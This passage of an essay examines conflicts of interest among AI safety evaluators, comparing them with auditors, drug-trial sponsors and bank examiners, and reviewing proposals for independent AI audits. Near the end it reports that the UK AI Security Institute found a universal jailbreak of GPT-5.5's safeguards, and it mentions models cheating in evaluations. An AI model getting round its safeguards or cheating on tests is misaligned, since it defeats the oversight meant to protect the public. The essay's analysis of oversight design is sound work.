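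Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked instead at how often companies later had to correct their accounts. Companies that had bought tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections, possibly because the auditor learned more about the business from the tax work. Companies that had bought unspecified services from it made more.

These studies are relevant to AI because they examine advising a client and then judging it, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. They don't give good reason to assume that advice usually corrupts a later judgement, and the tax result supports METR's view that working closely with a company can improve a review. But auditors have stronger reasons to be careful than AI evaluators do. An evaluator who misses something mostly risks embarrassment, while an auditor can be sued by investors and lose its licence.

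Most of the studies also measured consulting fees, so they can't separate the effects of self-review from those of the financial motive. An unpaid adviser has only the self-review problem, and these studies provide very little evidence of how serious it is.

### How sponsors affect research

Medicine has the most evidence about whether funding changes published findings. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, published *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* in 2017. The review, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

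Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37. If half of the independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

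Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies randomized patients about as carefully as the others, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that those checks do not detect.

Some of the difference may not come from bias, since a company might pay for large trials only when it already has good reason to think a drug will work. But this can't easily explain the results when rival companies tested the same drugs against each other. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer drugs for schizophrenia, 33 of which had a drug company as sponsor. In 90% of the sponsored comparisons, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine,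 and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, lists three claims that can't all be true.

Heres and colleagues traced the problem to choices that looked reasonable on their own. A sponsor could favour its drug without inventing any data by comparing it with an unusually high or low dose of the competitor, choosing patients likely to respond well, or emphasising the outcome on which the drug did best.

AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide which tasks to use, how many attempts to give the model, and how to count runs in which it cheats. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely, and METR published all of them. An evaluator who published only one could seriously mislead readers without writing anything false. Experience in medicine suggests that checking whether each step was done competently would not catch this.

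The comparison with drug trials fits some AI evaluations better than others. Drug companies often design the trial, analyse the data and help to write the paper. An AI developer that publishes its own test results is in a similar position, as OpenAI was with FrontierMath. METR chooses its own methods and accepts no fee, so applying the 1.27 figure to its reports would be a mistake. Drug trials also compare treatments using outcomes that doctors agree on, such as survival, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure.

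Sponsors can also leave unfavourable trials unpublished, which would distort the evidence in medicine just as silent exits could distort the record of AI evaluations.

### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

When METR can't remove a conflict, its main response is to disclose it. But in an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse.

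Students had to estimate the value of the coins in several jars, and earned more for being accurate. They saw each jar briefly from a distance. Before answering, they received a suggestion from another student, the adviser, who could examine the jar closely. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was high, but students learned about this incentive in only one of them.

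| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Students trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by more than the students discounted them. As a result, the students earned less money with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

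Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects people to discount a suggestion can exaggerate to make up for it. An adviser may also feel less guilty about exaggerating, because the other person has had fair warning.

Later experiments produced mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the harmful effect of disclosure again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). But in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found in a different advice game that disclosure had no clear effect on how truthful advisers were or how much people trusted them.

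The effect of disclosure also depends on what else the adviser has to lose. Church and Kuang (2009) let people pay to punish advisers, and found that disclosure then helped. In the experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down.

AI evaluators resemble the advisers in these later experiments more than the students who gave advice in the coin-jar experiment. Evaluators publish under their own names, expect to write more reports, and can refuse some conflicts, whereas the students advised strangers and had no reputation to protect. The coin-jar result is therefore not a good reason for evaluators to disclose less, but it is a reason to doubt that disclosing a conflict makes it harmless.

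Readers of AI evaluations also have a harder job than the students, who could at least see the coins. When METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic, readers had to decide how much to discount the assessment without seeing its most important evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. METR understandably gave them no way to calculate that discount.

Professionals also find it hard to adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying both the quality of the trial and who had paid for it. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the funding came from industry as when it came from the government. Disclosure of industry funding lowered their trust in excellent trials about as much as in poor ones.

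By contrast, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) found that disclosure made no detectable difference to how peer reviewers for a medical journal rated papers. They randomly chose which reviewers of about 1,500 submitted papers would see the authors' conflicts of interest. Some experts may therefore overreact to a disclosure while others ignore it. If the same is true of people who read AI evaluations, an honest evaluator could lose credibility by disclosing a harmless tie, and a biased one could disclose a serious tie and still be trusted.

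### Why AI evaluation is harder to study

Research in other fields relies on large samples, which AI evaluation doesn't have. In the invented example, the honest evaluator reports favourably on 78% of models, and the evaluator who softens half of its adverse findings reports favourably on 89%. Although this bias is large and harmful, a study would need about 175 reports from each kind of evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. By comparison, METR lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023.

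A study would need a smaller sample if several evaluators examined each model, because differences between models would matter less. Baghai and Becker had this advantage when several agencies rated the same company. But there are only a few qualified evaluators, and most have worked with the leading developers, so it would be hard to find a comparison group without such ties.

The small number of developers probably makes bias more likely. A large accounting firm can lose one client without much harm, while an evaluator of the most advanced closed models has perhaps half a dozen companies to work with. However, the small number also means that journalists and other researchers read each important report closely. Gujarat's auditors received far less attention before the experiment.

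Nearly all of this research is about money, but many evaluators charge nothing. METR's equivalent of a fee is continued access to models, and no study has measured how that affects an evaluator's findings. Access could influence evaluators less than money because it doesn't make anyone rich, or more because those who took the job to reduce AI risks may care more about seeing the next model than about any fee. The studies of auditors and credit raters can't settle this, because the people they studied usually had little trouble getting to see a client's books.

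The most serious limit is that AI evaluations have no settled measure of the truth to be checked against. Researchers caught Gujarat's auditors by measuring the smoke again, and caught the credit raters by seeing which companies defaulted. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model poses little risk of catastrophe, most likely no catastrophe will happen anyway, and the report will look correct.

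Evaluators could make their errors easier to detect by also predicting smaller and more frequent events. For example, METR could estimate how often a company's monitoring will miss a model breaking its instructions over the next six months, and the company could later report what it found. Researchers would then have some outcomes to compare with the evaluators' reports, and could see whether evaluators were consistently too optimistic about developers they had ties to. The company would still control much of the evidence, and good forecasts of small failures wouldn't guarantee good forecasts of large ones.

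## Separating roles and changing who appoints evaluators

A structural safeguard, such as ending an evaluator's other business with the developer, removes at least part of a conflict of interest that disclosure would leave in place. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to try such safeguards, because the same auditors reported more honestly when the terms of their work changed.

The table sets out six safeguards, roughly from weakest to strongest.

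| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for advice and evaluation | People judging their own advice | The organisation gains from both kinds of work | Evaluators lose the help of colleagues who know the developer |
| No other business with the developer | Fear of losing other contracts, and judging the organisation's own paid advice | The evaluation fee and future access | Excludes firms with useful experience |
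| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Loyalty to a recent employer, and hope of a job | Friendships and older ties | Shrinks a small pool of experts |
| Several evaluators at once | The influence of any one evaluator's bias | Pressures that all of them share | Uses more experts and spreads secrets further |
| Pooled or public funding | Fear of losing the developer's fee | Dependence on access | Someone has to raise and distribute the money |
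| Appointment by someone else | The need to please the developer to be hired again | The appointing body's own interests | The appointing body needs expertise and legal powers |

The order is only approximate because the safeguards address different ties between evaluators and developers. For example, a ban on other business with the developer doesn't remove the conflict of interest for an evaluator who hopes to get a job there.

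### Separating advice from evaluation

An organisation can have one team advise a developer and another evaluate it. Companies planning a merger do something similar with "clean teams", whose members may see the other company's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

Evaluators can more easily say that advice was bad if a separate team gave it. But they would still be criticising their colleagues, and their managers would still want to keep the developer as a client. Separate teams also suit large firms better than small ones. If METR divided its 25 technical staff into two teams, both would be small.

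A ban on other business is stricter. American law introduced one for company auditors after the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Section 201 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 now forbids auditors of public companies to sell certain services to the companies they audit, including:

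- bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management, legal and investment banking services.

Auditors may still sell tax advice and most other services if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance.

Most of the banned services would have an auditor check its own work, make decisions for the client or argue the client's case. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from judging a monitoring system it built or a risk report it wrote for a developer. It would probably still allow comments like METR's on Anthropic's drafts. Financial auditors also point out mistakes for a company to correct before it publishes its accounts.

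Section 201 covers services that an auditor sells to its client, so it would not clearly apply to Accenture, which is largely Anthropic's customer and business partner. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule fits better because it bars auditors from direct business relationships with their clients, except as ordinary consumers of what the client sells. Under such a rule, Accenture's programmers could probably use Claude Code, but Accenture could not evaluate Anthropic while running a joint business group with it.

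New York City defines independence differently. An employer there that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either.

Applied to Claude, this definition would exclude Accenture, which helps other businesses adopt Claude. A literal reading might also exclude METR, which uses AI companies' models in its own research. That would be absurd, since almost everyone qualified to evaluate a general-purpose model also uses one. A rule for AI developers would need to distinguish using a model from earning money by selling it to others.

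Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want auditors to examine a company's safety practices as a whole, with deep access to confidential information, and to keep this work strictly separate from consulting. The many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, so evaluators helped write these rules too, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

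Under the proposal, an audit firm also should not depend on any one client for a material share of its revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would work for AI because there are so few leading developers.

For example, an evaluator with six developers as clients, all paying the same fee, and no other income would get about 17% of its revenue from each, which exceeds even the looser limit. To meet the 10% limit, it would have to earn at least 40% of its revenue from other sources.

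Accenture would easily meet a 10% revenue limit, because 10% of its revenue is about $7 billion. A revenue limit therefore favours large consultancies, which are also the firms most likely to have other business with developers. The limit makes sense only alongside a rule about that other business.

### People who change jobs

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a developer. Section 206 of Sarbanes–Oxley bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit in the previous year while employed by the firm. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have been examining.

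Making a tester wait a year before taking a job with the developer makes the job only a little less tempting. In the earlier hypothetical case, a tester hoped for a job that would pay $3 million more over four years, and a harsh finding cost the tester $300,000 on average. With a one-year wait, the job would pay $2.25 million more over the same four years, and a harsh finding would still cost the tester $225,000 on average. The wait would matter more if the developer refused to hold the job open.

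It would also be hard to enforce. In California, where many AI companies are based, employers generally can't use contracts to stop people from taking another job. Sarbanes–Oxley avoids this problem by disqualifying the audit firm instead of forbidding the person to move. But if hiring one of METR's staff disqualified METR from evaluating Anthropic, Anthropic could use a generous job offer to get rid of METR when it found METR troublesome. A rule for AI would have to prevent this, perhaps by making the developer wait before hiring the person instead.

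Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, but accept that long ones might exclude too many experts. They suggest letting people who recently left a developer work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, while someone else leads the audit. They say the lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, and everyone else involved should disclose any they hold. Former employees of private AI companies can't always sell their shares quickly, so a total ban on shareholding might keep them out of auditing for years.

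A lead auditor in name only could let a subcontractor with a conflict of interest do all the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which would at least give them a personal reason to check the findings.

### Several evaluators at once

If one evaluator has a close tie to a developer, another might catch what it overlooks. This works only if they don't overlook the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, study audits of AI agents, including audits carried out by other AI agents, and use a formula from probability theory to show how much a second reviewer adds:

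Chance that both miss a fault = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two reviewers' chances of missing the fault, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. ρ is zero if their mistakes are unrelated, and one if two equally good reviewers always miss the same faults.

The formula works for people too. Suppose two evaluators each miss 30% of risky models:

| Correlation (ρ) | Risky models that both miss |
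|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

Adding evaluators helps less when their judgments are correlated. If *n* similar evaluators have a correlation of ρ between their judgments, they provide the equivalent of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred evaluators provide fewer than two. In an example that Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent opinions.

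Evaluators who share an office, donors and a fear of losing access to Anthropic probably make correlated mistakes. This is an argument for keeping Accenture alongside METR, even though Accenture has the larger financial conflict, because the two have different reasons to be lenient.

Two evaluators would also have to answer the same question to catch each other's leniency. Apollo Research and Transluce are both working inside OpenAI but are studying different things, so if one is too lenient, the other may never look at the evidence that would show it. Experts are scarce, so having two teams examine the same question is probably worth doing only for the most important conclusions.

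### Changing who pays and who appoints

Even an evaluator with no other business may hesitate to offend the company that pays its fee. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work.

A small levy on AI companies could raise substantial funding. If the companies together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's yearly funding at £66 million.

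They think insurers have a strong reason to want accurate reports, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. This argument is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because policies have limits. A disaster that killed thousands of people might cost the insurer no more than a much smaller one, so an insurer might pay for careful work on data leaks and neglect the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers.

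Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence about which works best. But they call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Pooling the money removes little of the conflict if the developer still chooses who receives it, because evaluators would know that the developer could pick a lenient one. Researchers in Gujarat changed both how auditors were funded and how they were chosen, assigning them at random.

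Random assignment is harder in AI because there are few qualified evaluators, and a lottery might send a cybersecurity specialist to assess biological risks. A regulator could instead choose from a list of qualified evaluators, but it would need to know enough to choose well and to resist lobbying from developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The nonprofit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The proposal is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes–Oxley created to supervise financial auditors.

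An evaluator appointed by a regulator could still depend on the developer for information. When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. This would make it riskier for a company to hide information. The evaluator would also rely less on the developer's goodwill, because it could publish a useful result without getting everything it asked for.

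### How Accenture and METR measure up

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September set conditions on ownership, other business and payment. It also asked developers to use several evaluators and let them report their disagreements. The letter called for direct communication with company boards, and asked that redactions be temporary and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.

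Neither of Anthropic's two best-known evaluators clearly meets all of these conditions.

| Condition | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator | Appears to meet it | Meets it |
| No other significant business with leading AI companies | Fails | Meets it, unless free use of models counts |
| Only temporary redactions, for narrow reasons | Has more limited rights to publish than METR | Falls short, because Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
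| Funding that would survive an unflattering report | Anthropic pays it directly | Donors pay it |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Has less access than METR | Comes close, but Anthropic can refuse requests |

METR does much better on money than on publication. Accenture's failure on the "other business" criterion is the most serious in the table, because Anthropic could not fix it by changing the evaluation contract. Either Accenture or Anthropic would have to give up some of their other work together.

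However, the letter has a large gap because it doesn't say who should choose the evaluators. A company could meet every condition and still pick the most sympathetic qualified organisation. The ban on other business would also exclude consultancies that compete with some of the signatories for this work. Those signatories therefore have an interest in the condition, though that doesn't make it wrong, since accountants have similar rules.

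Ghanem and Al-Bander would give an audit three grades instead, each from 0 to 3.

- *Principal independence* concerns who controls and pays the auditor. Someone who reviews their own work gets 0, a second team in the same organisation gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the company under audit gets 2. Grade 3 requires an outside party to appoint and pay the auditor, with access rights it can enforce.
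- *Substrate independence* concerns AI components that the auditor shares with the system under audit. An auditor that uses the same model to look for that model's faults gets 0, because it may have the same blind spots.
- *Evidence independence* concerns who could have altered the evidence without the auditor noticing. Ordinary logs kept by the provider get 1, and records that specially secured hardware produces and vouches for get 3.

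The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 overall if it relied on the company's own model or on the audited agent's account of itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that averaging the grades would hide such a weakness, since someone seeking an undeserved good report needs only one way to get it.

On this scale, Accenture would score 2 for principal independence. METR is harder to place, because donors pay it but Anthropic invited it in and can end its access. It would probably also score 2, although its financial conflict is much smaller than Accenture's. The scale gives the same score to every separate organisation the company pays, whether or not that organisation has billions of dollars of other business with the company.

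The scale is more useful for showing problems that better appointment rules would not fix. METR's November assessment relied heavily on Anthropic's internal data. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered the data, but if METR could not have detected a change, the evidence would get at most 1. The overall grade would stay the same even if a regulator appointed METR.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model how many faults different auditors would report. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, a separate organisation paid by the company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator reports all of them. They chose these figures for illustration, so the model can't show how much it would help to have a regulator appoint the auditor. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence, though it comes from a very different industry.

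### The EU code and the White House Accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Brundage and colleagues. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

The requirement also applies only if a company can find qualified evaluators. This exception is reasonable while the field is small, but it makes a strict definition of independence risky. If the definition excluded most existing evaluators, developers could more easily say that they had looked and found nobody.

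Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

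It had no dates at first. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have held a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance.

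The companies have not agreed a date by which the auditors must finish anything.

The order of the deadlines could create a new conflict. Companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so a company short of time may ask its new auditor to help write them, which nothing published about the accord forbids. The auditor would then judge controls against standards it had helped design.

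Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define an auditor's qualifications or independence, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but her criticism is right. The published terms would let a company hire a firm that helped build its safety controls, or a business partner like Accenture.

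| Rule | Who hires the evaluator | Treatment of other ties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | The audit committee of the client's board | Bans specific services | Binding |
| New York City's rules on hiring tools | The employer or the tool's vendor | Excludes people involved with the tool or with a financial interest | Binding |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Requires an independent evaluator | Voluntary, but helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act |
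| White House Accord | The developer | Requires independence but doesn't define it | Voluntary |

None of these rules takes the choice of evaluator away from the company and its business partners. Sarbanes–Oxley comes closest, because it requires the directors on an audit committee to be independent of management. The White House could copy this without new legislation by asking the board committees to choose the auditors as well as receive their reports. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, who may not want an evaluator to delay a profitable model.

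The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says some of its measures might eventually become law. The companies could use those meetings to agree on a definition of independence, though they would be setting the rules for their own evaluators.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's embedded team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks it supervises. They see confidential records, talk to staff and learn the business over months or years, much as METR hopes to do at Anthropic.

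However, bank examiners get their authority from Congress. Federal law lets them investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. If they find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR, by contrast, works at Anthropic under an agreement.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | A government agency | METR and Anthropic, by agreement |
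| Who pays | The agency, from fees that banks must pay | METR's donors |
| Access | A legal right to the bank's records | What Anthropic agrees to provide |
| Response to a serious problem | The agency can order changes | METR can publish its conclusions |
| What the public learns | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | METR's conclusions, with Anthropic's redactions |

One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can tell the public what it thinks. It can't order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is its main source of power, and redactions weaken METR more than they would weaken a bank examiner.

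Legal powers don't remove every conflict. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. They had the authority to act but had come to trust the banks' judgement, a familiarity threat that embedded evaluators also face.

Some financial firms could also choose their supervisor. In 2007, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. This gave it a reason to attract and keep large firms, much like an evaluator competing for clients. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

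So the bank comparison describes what METR's role could become better than it describes the role today. To make it accurate, a law would have to give someone outside the company the power to appoint evaluators, guarantee their access and act on their findings. The evaluator would not need to hold all these powers. A small nonprofit could do the technical work while a government agency held the right to demand records and order changes.

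### Do government institutes escape the problem?

A government institute doesn't need fees from the developers it evaluates. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that public bodies should design more of the tests when a risk is serious and both developers and private evaluators have competing interests. Government bodies can also use classified information, which helps with risks such as biological weapons. The disadvantages are the cost and the danger that private expertise never develops.

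Money is only part of the problem. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found it the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.5 to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

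The institute's experts needed six hours to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version before release.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The company had no obligation to wait for the institute or follow its advice. The article did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and accepted that the new safeguards might be robust.

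OpenAI could point to other testers as well as its own assurances, but it had chosen and hired those testers itself. The institute that found the original fault was the obvious one to check the repair. It said publicly that it had not verified the final safeguards, which let readers discount OpenAI's assurances. It could not do more because, like METR, it had no legal power to delay the release.

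The case also shows how a government institute can end up both evaluating and advising a developer. The institute found a weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and a later test would partly have judged how well OpenAI responded to the institute's findings. This is a mild form of self-review, but it was probably justified, because a public body that finds a way round a model's safeguards should tell the developer even if doing so makes it less independent.

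Access is a more serious difficulty, since the institute needs a developer's permission just as METR does. It may be less afraid of losing access than a small nonprofit is, because a developer that shut out the British government would attract a lot of attention and might encourage Parliament to make access compulsory. But ministers may have told the public that they can see dangerous models before release, and would be embarrassed if access ended.

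Governments also have their own interests in AI companies. According to Transformer, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using one of Anthropic's most advanced models in April, while the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. CAISI, the US testing body, is therefore part of a government that was both a customer and a legal opponent of a company CAISI might test, and whether officials want a favourable or a damaging report could change from month to month.

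The same government appoints CAISI's director. The Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then reversed its decision while Burns was being brought on board. Appointing a former developer employee would have raised the usual questions about loyalty, but the sudden reversal also raises doubts about how freely any director could publish a finding that the administration disliked.

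Government evaluators can be secretive as well. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. The letter argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on AI legislation, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a government treats a favoured company more gently than its rivals.

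The UK institute publishes more about its methods and results than most government evaluators do. It has over 100 technical staff and is several times the size of METR. Its public funding and size make it less dependent on developers than most private evaluators are. It would still need a legal right to test the final version of a model, and some protection from ministers, before it could do for AI what bank examiners are supposed to do for banks.
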